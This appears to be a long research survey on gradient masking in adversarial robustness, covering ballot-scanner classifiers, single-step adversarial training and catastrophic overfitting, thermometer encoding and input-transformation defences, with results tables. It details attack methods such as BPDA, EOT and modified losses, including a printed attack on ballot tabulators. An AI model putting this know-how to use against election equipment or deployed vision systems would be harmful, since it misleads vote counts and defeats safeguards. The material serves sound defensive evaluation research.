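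The next table gives the percentage robust accuracy under APGD with each loss. The first six rows are for models trained on bubbles and swatches, and the last two are for a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles.

| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| SimpleCNN, modified DLR | 100 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
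| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 (clear only), cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 (clear only), modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

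With the modified loss, every model reached 0% at the full budget and no model's figure rose with the budget. SimpleCNN's 50% had different causes at 16/255 and 32/255. At 16/255, both attacks turned every blank bubble into a mark and failed on every filled one, so the model really was harder to fool into reading a filled bubble as blank, at least for these attacks. At 32/255, the filled bubbles were vulnerable too, but the cross-entropy attack still failed on nearly all of them because their gradients were zero.

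At the common budget of 8/255, the new loss made a large difference only to the ResNet-20 trained with swatches. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles withstood attacks using either loss at that budget, so masking doesn't account for all of its apparent robustness.

On other tasks, the full DLR loss does better than cross-entropy on average but not always. Across 43 defended models, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested one CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with the plain margin.

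Yu and colleagues prefer to fix cross-entropy itself. An earlier method by two of them divides the logits by the gap between the largest two before applying the softmax, which makes the gap exactly 1. This would also work with two classes, because the losing class would always have a probability of about 0.27. Their new version recalculates the best scale at every step, but the gain is small. It lowers robust accuracy on one leading CIFAR-10 model from 65.96% to 65.95%.

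### What survives printing

A dishonest printer can add noise only to blank bubbles, because voters fill them in after printing. This limits how much the masking mattered in practice. SimpleCNN had zero gradients only on filled bubbles, so they never protected it from this attacker. ResNet-20 did have zero gradients on blank bubbles.

For the physical test, the team used the models trained with swatches. They printed 500 attacked blank bubbles per model on an office laser printer, scanned them and cleaned up the scans with a denoising network. With noise limited to 16/255, which the team judged invisible on paper, all six models misread every attacked bubble in digital form. After printing and scanning, the SVM still misread all of them, though it also misread 15% of blank bubbles with no noise. CaiT misread 86.4%, Twins 15.6%, ResNet-20 3.8%, and SimpleCNN and VGG-16 none.

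Laser printers reproduce grey as patterns of black dots, which destroys much of the faint signal. But the attacks did not model the printer or the denoiser, so the printed results are also upper bounds on robustness. An attacker who modelled them might do better.

Even a low success rate could matter in a close race. Suppose one candidate leads by 45% to 43%, 12% of voters leave the race blank, and every ballot has noise on the trailing candidate's bubble. If the tabulator misreads that noise as a mark, a blank vote becomes a vote for the trailing candidate, and a vote for the leader becomes a double vote. The machine returns ballots with double votes, but the team assumes that 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway and lose their vote. The trailing candidate then ties the race once the tabulator misreads about 8% of the noisy bubbles. By this estimate, the printed attack would have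 changed the result with the SVM, CaiT or Twins, but not with the other three models.

Kamal and colleagues printed 144,000 attacked bubbles, half of them filled, and asked six election-security experts which noise levels people would miss. VGG-16 again misread no printed bubbles under the ℓ∞ attack at 16/255. An attack with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixels, lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 70.8% and CaiT's to 50.1%. A model would score 50.1% if it misread nearly every blank bubble and no filled ones. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had seemed strongest in digital tests, so those tests did not reliably predict which attack would work on paper.

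### Undefended models as baselines

Lee and Chandrakasan reported gradient masking in ordinary image classifiers five years before the ballot team, who believed they were the first to see it in classifiers without defences. In one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255, aiming the attack at the second most likely class reduced robust accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM, and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. In the ballot models, the same fault can stop PGD completely.

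Researchers usually use undefended models as the baseline when they judge a defence or compare network designs. If the baseline masks its gradients, the ranking can be reversed. Among the six ballot models trained with swatches, a cross-entropy attack at 64/255 made ResNet-20 look the most robust, with 64.5% to CaiT's 9.0%. With the modified loss, CaiT kept 9.2% and ResNet-20 had 0%. An evaluator can catch this by counting exact zeros in the baseline's gradients and attacking it with a logit-based loss as well as cross-entropy.

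Low-precision networks need the same check. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found "fake robustness" to FGSM and PGD in binary networks, an extreme case of quantisation, and improved the attacks by rescaling the network's outputs without changing its predictions. In vision transformers, the rounding can also happen in the attention layers, which use their own softmax steps to weigh up different parts of a picture. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024) traced masked gradients to underflow in these steps. A loss that skips only the final softmax doesn't prevent this underflow, so the attacker also has to scale down the inputs to the attention softmaxes.

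## Single-step adversarial training: a model that learns to mislead its attacker

Distilled networks and ballot classifiers lost their gradients because their logits grew too large, and neither was trained with an attack. In adversarial training, an attack follows the model's own gradient to produce adversarial examples, and the model learns from them with their correct labels. Training can therefore succeed either by making the model robust or by making its gradient so misleading that the attack produces only harmless examples. The second outcome is common when the attack takes a single step, as FGSM does.

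### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the change δ that raises the loss most on a given picture. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Engineers approximately solve the inner problem by running an attack on each batch of training pictures, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

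Training with PGD works well but is slow, because every attack step needs another gradient computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that one epoch, a full pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM. On larger datasets the difference amounts to days, which is why researchers wanted the one-step version to work.

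### Two solutions with the same training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that replacing the inner maximum with FGSM's output changes the problem. A flexible enough network can now reach a low training loss in two very different ways. In the first, no permitted change causes a high loss:

L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0

In the second, which they call a degenerate minimum, FGSM finds only weak changes although much more damaging ones exist:

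L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x + δ)

FGSM's straight-line approximation is inaccurate if the loss curves sharply close to the image, because the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the permitted region. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted.

A picture with a single value can show the effect. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 20 as the value increases, except within 0.002 of the original picture, where it falls at a rate of 40. The attacker can change the value by up to 0.031. The gradient at the picture is −40, so FGSM subtracts the full 0.031, which lowers the loss by 0.5. Adding 0.031 would have raised it by 0.5. The attack fails because the gradient at the picture points the wrong way, not because it has vanished; it is steeper there than elsewhere.

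### An early sign in handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues had already recorded a symptom of this on MNIST. They trained networks on FGSM examples and then attacked each one with FGSM, computing the perturbations either on the network itself or on a substitute trained on its labels. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Training ε | Attack ε | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
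|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With a training ε of 0.15, the direct attack did much worse than the transferred one, so attacks using the model's own gradient were missing adversarial examples that attacks made on the substitute found. With a training ε of 0.3, the direct attack did better than the transferred one at the larger attack budget, as expected when the gradient is useful.

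Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small changes masks the gradient, while training against larger ones blocks the transfer attack. The second conclusion is less secure as a claim about robustness because they used only FGSM. A multi-step attack might have succeeded where both versions of FGSM failed.

### The evidence from ImageNet

The clearest early case was a version of Google's image classifier Inception v3 that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used a variant of FGSM that moves each picture towards the class with the lowest probability. Multi-step attacks still fooled the network, but they rarely transferred between models, so the researchers expected it to withstand black-box attackers.

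Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found otherwise. Under the one-step attack with ε = 16/256, the standard network misclassified 69.6% of images and the adversarially trained network only 26.6%, not far above its 22.0% error on clean images. When they computed the adversarial examples on another network, Inception v4, the adversarially trained network's error rose to 36.3%, and its worst error across a wider set of transfer attacks was 40.8%.

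Training had made the attack itself weaker. Adversarial pictures computed on the trained network caused an error of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for pictures computed on the standard Inception v3. If the trained network had only memorised what its own adversarial examples look like, those examples should still have fooled Inception v4 about as often as the standard network's did.

The one-step attack also reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the trained network, compared with 19% on the standard network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 on the standard network to 0.02 on the trained one. However, the average gradient size was larger in the trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10. Counting zero gradients, which exposes the fault in the ballot classifiers,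 would not reveal the problem here.

### A random first step

If the misleading curvature lies close to the picture, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM attack does this:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)
x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The attacker first moves every value by α in a random direction, then computes one gradient at the new point and uses the rest of the budget to follow it. In the one-value example, a random step of 0.0155 leaves the misleading region and lands where the slope is 20 and points the right way. If the random step was upwards, the attack reaches 0.031 and succeeds, but if it was downwards, the second step returns to the original picture.

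Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2, so on a full-sized picture about half the values move by the full budget and the other half end up where they started. Even so, the random step raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

They also tried an ordinary two-step attack, which follows the gradient both times. It caused more errors than the version with a random first step on the standard network (86.3% against 80.0%), but fewer on the adversarially trained one (58.3% against 64.8%). A random first step therefore helped the attacker more there than a step along the network's own gradient. This reversal did not occur in a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, though the random step helped there too.

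Training on R+FGSM examples does not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples using other, fixed networks instead. Those examples don't depend on the weights being trained, so training cannot reduce the loss by weakening them. For Inception v3, this reduced the worst error under transfer attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. An Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the defences. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start still worked about as well as before.

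### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training with a different random start. Their method starts at a random point in the permitted region, takes an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clips the result back to that region. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the trained network had 46.06% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The same training without the random start gave 0.00%.

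This robustness was real in at least one setting. For small MNIST networks with ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues computed the exact share of images that the network would classify correctly under every permitted change. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

But when they increased the step size to 2ε, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again. They found that the failure happens suddenly, partway through training, and named it catastrophic overfitting.

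Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone measuring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. The average cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at an image was no longer a good guide to the gradients around it.

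Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at much shorter intervals. Most of it happened within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Over 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The preceding 200 to 300 batches gave a short warning, as the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. After the collapse, robust accuracy under three-step PGD was 86%. That attack used steps of 2/255, so it could not reach the edge of the 8/255 budget.

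Longer PGD runs can also miss the problem. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, tested with 50-step PGD and report that networks trained with randomised FGSM often resisted gradient-based attacks but had no robustness to an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Pan describes a training run in which the model kept a high PGD accuracy on held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set.

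### Remedies and how well they hold up

A random start postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start moved the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still 0% at 10/255.

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every value in their PGD examples to change by exactly ε up or down, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and FGSM's straight-line assumption is more accurate over short distances. In support, they found that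 plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random version (45.35% and 45.60%). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts help a network recover after a collapse. Its experiments dropped the random start and used a few batches of PGD training whenever the network collapsed, and the network regained its robustness each time.

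Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and grows as they diverge, so it discourages the curvature that makes FGSM fail. GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but it made training about three times slower.

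They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine similarity between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deeper networks.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, penalise a different symptom of gradient masking. In a network without masking, examples from FGSM and its multi-step version produce similar logits, but in their FGSM-trained network the logits diverged as masking developed. One of their penalties keeps the two sets of logits close. *SORA* (2026) groups the many later remedies mainly by whether they add randomness, add a penalty or adjust the attack's step size.

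*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty training methods using the same network, ResNet-18, and no extra data. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise, LIET (an earlier method by Pan and colleagues) removes label information during training, and ELLE penalises a curved loss.

| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
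|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |
| LIET | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 43 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 |
| FGSM, random start | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| FGSM | 42.49 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| ELLE | 47.19 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 49 |

Plain FGSM scores above 0% here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. This selection method seems to have failed for ELLE, whose AutoAttack average and spread are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. By the same arithmetic, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD.

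The best one-step methods now come within a point of PGD training in less than half the time, but some are unreliable on harder data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that looks for training examples whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it, as in the one-value example. A few of these appear before the collapse, and penalising them is meant to prevent it. In the Tiny-ImageNet benchmark results Pan reports, a version of this method averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least some runs must have collapsed.

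### What happens to the weights

Pan's own remedy uses a running average of the weights, which many training procedures already keep. In the run that Pan tracked, the averaged network still had a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% while the current one collapsed. The remedy measures accuracy under PGD after each epoch and replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points from its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, but none of four did with it, and those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too.

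To see why training does not correct the collapse, Pan moved the weights step by step from their averaged values to their collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into masking because the training loss barely changes as they do. This is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' point that either solution can have a low training loss.

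Pan's result may understate how much masking lowers the training loss. Pan measured only the first few hundred batches after the collapse and used heavily softened labels, which keep the loss fairly high even on images the network classifies correctly. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on the training attack doubled within an epoch, which suggests that the loss fell considerably.

Other recent work describes the collapse in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden pattern planted in its training data. On this view,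 the FGSM change becomes the pattern. That would explain the high accuracy on FGSM examples, but not the earlier finding that these examples are weaker against other networks.

### Logit pairing and TRADES

Masking can also arise when the training loss compares a model's outputs on clean and altered pictures, as in logit pairing, which penalises the difference between their logits. A network can reduce that penalty by becoming robust or by making the attack too weak to change its logits. Wong and colleagues list logit pairing among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated. Pan saw a similar effect when a related penalty compared the altered picture with the attack's random starting point instead of the clean picture. Training flattened the loss in the direction that the attack used, and robustness disappeared.

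TRADES, a widely used method, adds a similar penalty but generates its training examples with multi-step PGD. This makes masking less likely but does not rule it out. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight, which makes some TRADES models look more robust than they are. Adding random noise to the training pictures reduced the problem.

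### Why PGD training has lasted

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so a sharp curve in the loss near the original image can mislead only the first step or two. The whole attack would fail only if the gradients were misleading across much of the permitted region. That can still happen when the attack takes few steps and the perturbation limit is large, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse at large limits.

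The results of multi-step adversarial training have held up well. Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated published defences in 2018 and found no obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept an accuracy of 47% at ε = 0.031. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, replacing 50-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 54.17% to 50.49%.

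Higher scores on the RobustBench leaderboard are harder to attribute to better training methods because, as Pan and Yao note, the leading models use much larger networks and, increasingly, hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Some of those images may closely resemble the test images, which could inflate robust accuracy even without gradient masking.

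## Thermometer encoding and image transformations: gradients broken by non-differentiable steps

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from 13 papers on the subject at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. They reproduced the published results using the designers' own, weaker attacks, and shared the results of their new attacks with the designers. The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh.

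The table gives the accuracy that remained. The first seven rows are the defences with obfuscated gradients, and the ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per colour value.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0 |
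| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55 |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15 |

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, fooling it 45% of the time. The last row shows that a defence can be weak even if it leaves the gradient intact. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples from a first, kept 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget where PGD training keeps over 70%.

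Three of the seven defences had shattered gradients. One, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its designers used it to detect adversarial examples, but told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. It missed adversarial examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence, so an attacker could get past it without knowing it was there. The other two, thermometer encoding and input transformations, put a non-differentiable step in front of the classifier.

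### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) based *Thermometer Encoding* on the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped develop in 2014. They tried to make the network's response less linear by converting each colour value into a row of zeros and ones before passing it to the network.

With l levels, entry k of the code for a value x is

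τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000, because 0.66 is greater than the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. A higher value has more ones, like a rising column of mercury. Each entry has its own weights in the network, so the network's response need not be proportional to the colour value. Rounding 0.66 to 0.65 would not have this effect, because the network would still multiply a single number by a single weight.

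A "one-hot" code, which marks the level with a single 1, also gives each level its own weights. But it makes 0.66 as different from 0.76 as from 0.13, whereas thermometer codes for nearby values differ in fewer places than those for distant values. The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* reports that the thermometer code did better than the one-hot code in most settings.

The encoding makes the input gradient useless. Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 changes none of the ten entries, so the derivative of every entry is zero. Just above 0.7, the seventh entry jumps from 0 to 1, where the derivative does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies the network's gradient by these derivatives, which gives zero for practically every picture. Unlike the gradient of a distilled network, this one is zero even in exact arithmetic, so higher precision would not help.

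The attacker can still change the codes. Buckman and colleagues used 16 levels, spaced 0.0625 apart. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 0.031 in either direction can flip at most one entry in each code. But if colour values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 93% of them would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip an entry.

Because ordinary PGD cannot run on such a network, Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It searches over codes instead of colour values. It represents each colour value as a weighted mixture of the permitted codes and adjusts the weights smoothly by following the gradient. At the end, it replaces each mixture with the nearest single code.

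They trained networks on adversarial examples from seven steps of this attack and reported a robust accuracy of 79.16% on CIFAR-10. The best previous figure, from PGD adversarial training, was 50.00%. The encoding increased the number of weights by only 0.08%, so they thought the extra weights were unlikely to explain the gain.

### Replacing the derivative

Athalye and colleagues' countermeasure, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is easiest to derive for a defence that cleans up a picture before classification. Let g be the clean-up step and f the classifier's loss, so that the attacker wants to increase f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the input gradient is

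∇ₓ f(g(x)) = g′(x) · ∇f(g(x))

where ∇f(g(x)) is the classifier's own gradient at the cleaned picture. The attacker can compute that part, because the classifier is an ordinary network. The problem is g′(x), the derivative of the clean-up step, which is zero or does not exist.

A clean-up step is supposed to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore treat g as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1:

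∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x))

This step needs some justification, because two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives. Suppose g rounds each colour value to one of eight levels, 1/7 apart. Its graph is a staircase with zero slope between jumps. Over the whole range, though, the output rises as much as the input does, so the average slope is 1, the same as the slope of the identity function at every point.

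The attacker passes the picture through the real clean-up step, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original picture. Each change is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but the gradients are accurate enough to eventually produce an adversarial example. Researchers had already used the same substitution, called the "straight-through estimator", to train networks with non-differentiable parts.

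The identity function can't stand in for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten or more. The general form of BPDA works for a non-differentiable layer anywhere in a network. The attacker finds a smooth function that roughly imitates the layer, runs the real layer when computing the network's output, and uses the smooth function's derivative when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used

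τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For the value 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives back 1111110000. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would make every entry zero.) Each of the first six entries rises at the same rate as x, so its derivative is 1, and the attacker gets an input gradient by adding the network's gradients for those six entries. This gradient is a crude guide because most of the six entries are too far from their thresholds to flip, and the sum leaves out the seventh, which would flip if x rose above 0.7.

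The attacker uses the smooth approximation only on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. If it also replaced the real encoding on the forward pass, the network's later layers would receive values such as 0.06 where the real encoding produces only 0 or 1, and the attacker would be looking for mistakes in a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

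### What remained of the 80%

A CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding and ordinary training had 50% accuracy under Buckman and colleagues' attack at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same ε and to 1% at half that value. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard network.

They also rebuilt the version with adversarial training and confirmed its robust accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA, but its accuracy fell to 30% under BPDA. PGD adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at this budget, so adding thermometer encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained only against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left it unable to cope with a stronger one. Training on BPDA examples might therefore have raised its accuracy above 30%.

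Buckman and colleagues' own evaluation contained evidence of the problem. In a black-box attack, adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack, LS-PGA, reduced it only to 80%, so it was missing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

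### Five ways to transform a picture

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the perturbation before the picture reached the classifier. They tested five transformations on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
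- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels.
- JPEG compression saves the picture at quality 75 out of 100 and opens it again.
- Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches, taken from a database of a million patches of unaltered photographs.

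The reconstruction in the fourth method looks for a picture z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the pixels the method kept and 0 for those it dropped, so the first term keeps z close to the original x at the kept pixels. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls how strongly the method favours a smooth picture. Faint adversarial noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so the smoothing tends to remove it.

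Guo and colleagues wanted the gradient to be hard to use. They dismissed median filtering, another way of smoothing a picture, because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and wrote that a strong transformation "should, therefore, be non-differentiable and randomized". Total variation minimisation and quilting have both properties. Quilting selects patches in a discrete step and can pick at random from the ten closest.

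Guo and colleagues tested their defences against an attacker who knew the network and its weights but not that the defender would transform the image. Networks trained on transformed images still classified up to 50% of these adversarial images correctly. Guo and colleagues also attacked a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples from several models. Under the DeepFool attack, that network's accuracy was 1.84%, while the networks that used cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting scored 44.92%, 44.69% and 34.54%. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the transformation from the attacker gave their defences an advantage. The network from Tramèr and colleagues used no transformation, so the attacker knew the whole model.

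Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge and chose the attack to suit each transformation. Cropping is random but differentiable, so they averaged the gradient over many random crops, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity function on the backward pass. Total variation minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they combined EOT with BPDA.

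Athalye and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The perturbation's length was 1% of the picture's, or roughly 1.3 of the 255 levels per colour value. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defences at this budget, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong class every time, which is harder than causing any mistake.

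Quilting failed even though every pixel in its output comes from an unaltered photograph. The attacker cannot add noise to the patches but can influence which ones quilting selects, because it selects those closest to the altered image.

The original measurements assumed a less informed attacker, so the new attacks do not refute them. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that quilting might hold up better if the attacker lacked full information about the process. But the paper by Guo and colleagues also argued that a transformation of this kind would be difficult to attack even for someone who knew it, and the new attacks refuted that claim. Athalye and colleagues broke the five transformations one at a time and did not attack combinations. They cited earlier work showing that several weak defences together are usually not much stronger than the best one alone.

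### Learned compression

Researchers have proposed lossy compression as a defence for almost a decade. In 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and bypassed the JPEG defence by computing gradients through it. More recent proposals replace JPEG with neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested several of these, partly to check claims that some of the same researchers had made earlier that year.

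Compression networks differ in what they aim for. Some minimise distortion, the average difference between the reconstructed picture and the original, and at strong compression this gives smooth, blurry results. Others also aim for realism, meaning that their outputs as a group should be hard to tell from real photographs. If compression removes the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic network invents a plausible new one. Training minimises

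rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where the rate is the number of bits in the compressed file, and λ and β set the importance of the other two terms.

Räber and colleagues put each compressor in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and attacked the pair. The table gives some of the accuracies at ε = 8/255. The "classifier only" attack leaves out the compressor, and the PGD attack computes gradients through it. The last two columns use BPDA, the first with the identity function and the second with a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. HiFiC is a high-realism counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

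| Compressor | No attack | Classifier only | PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 10.01 | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 56.84 | 6.65 | 32.19 | 7.98 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 57.59 | 9.01 | 27.24 | 4.98 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.14 | 8.60 | 33.58 | 12.12 |
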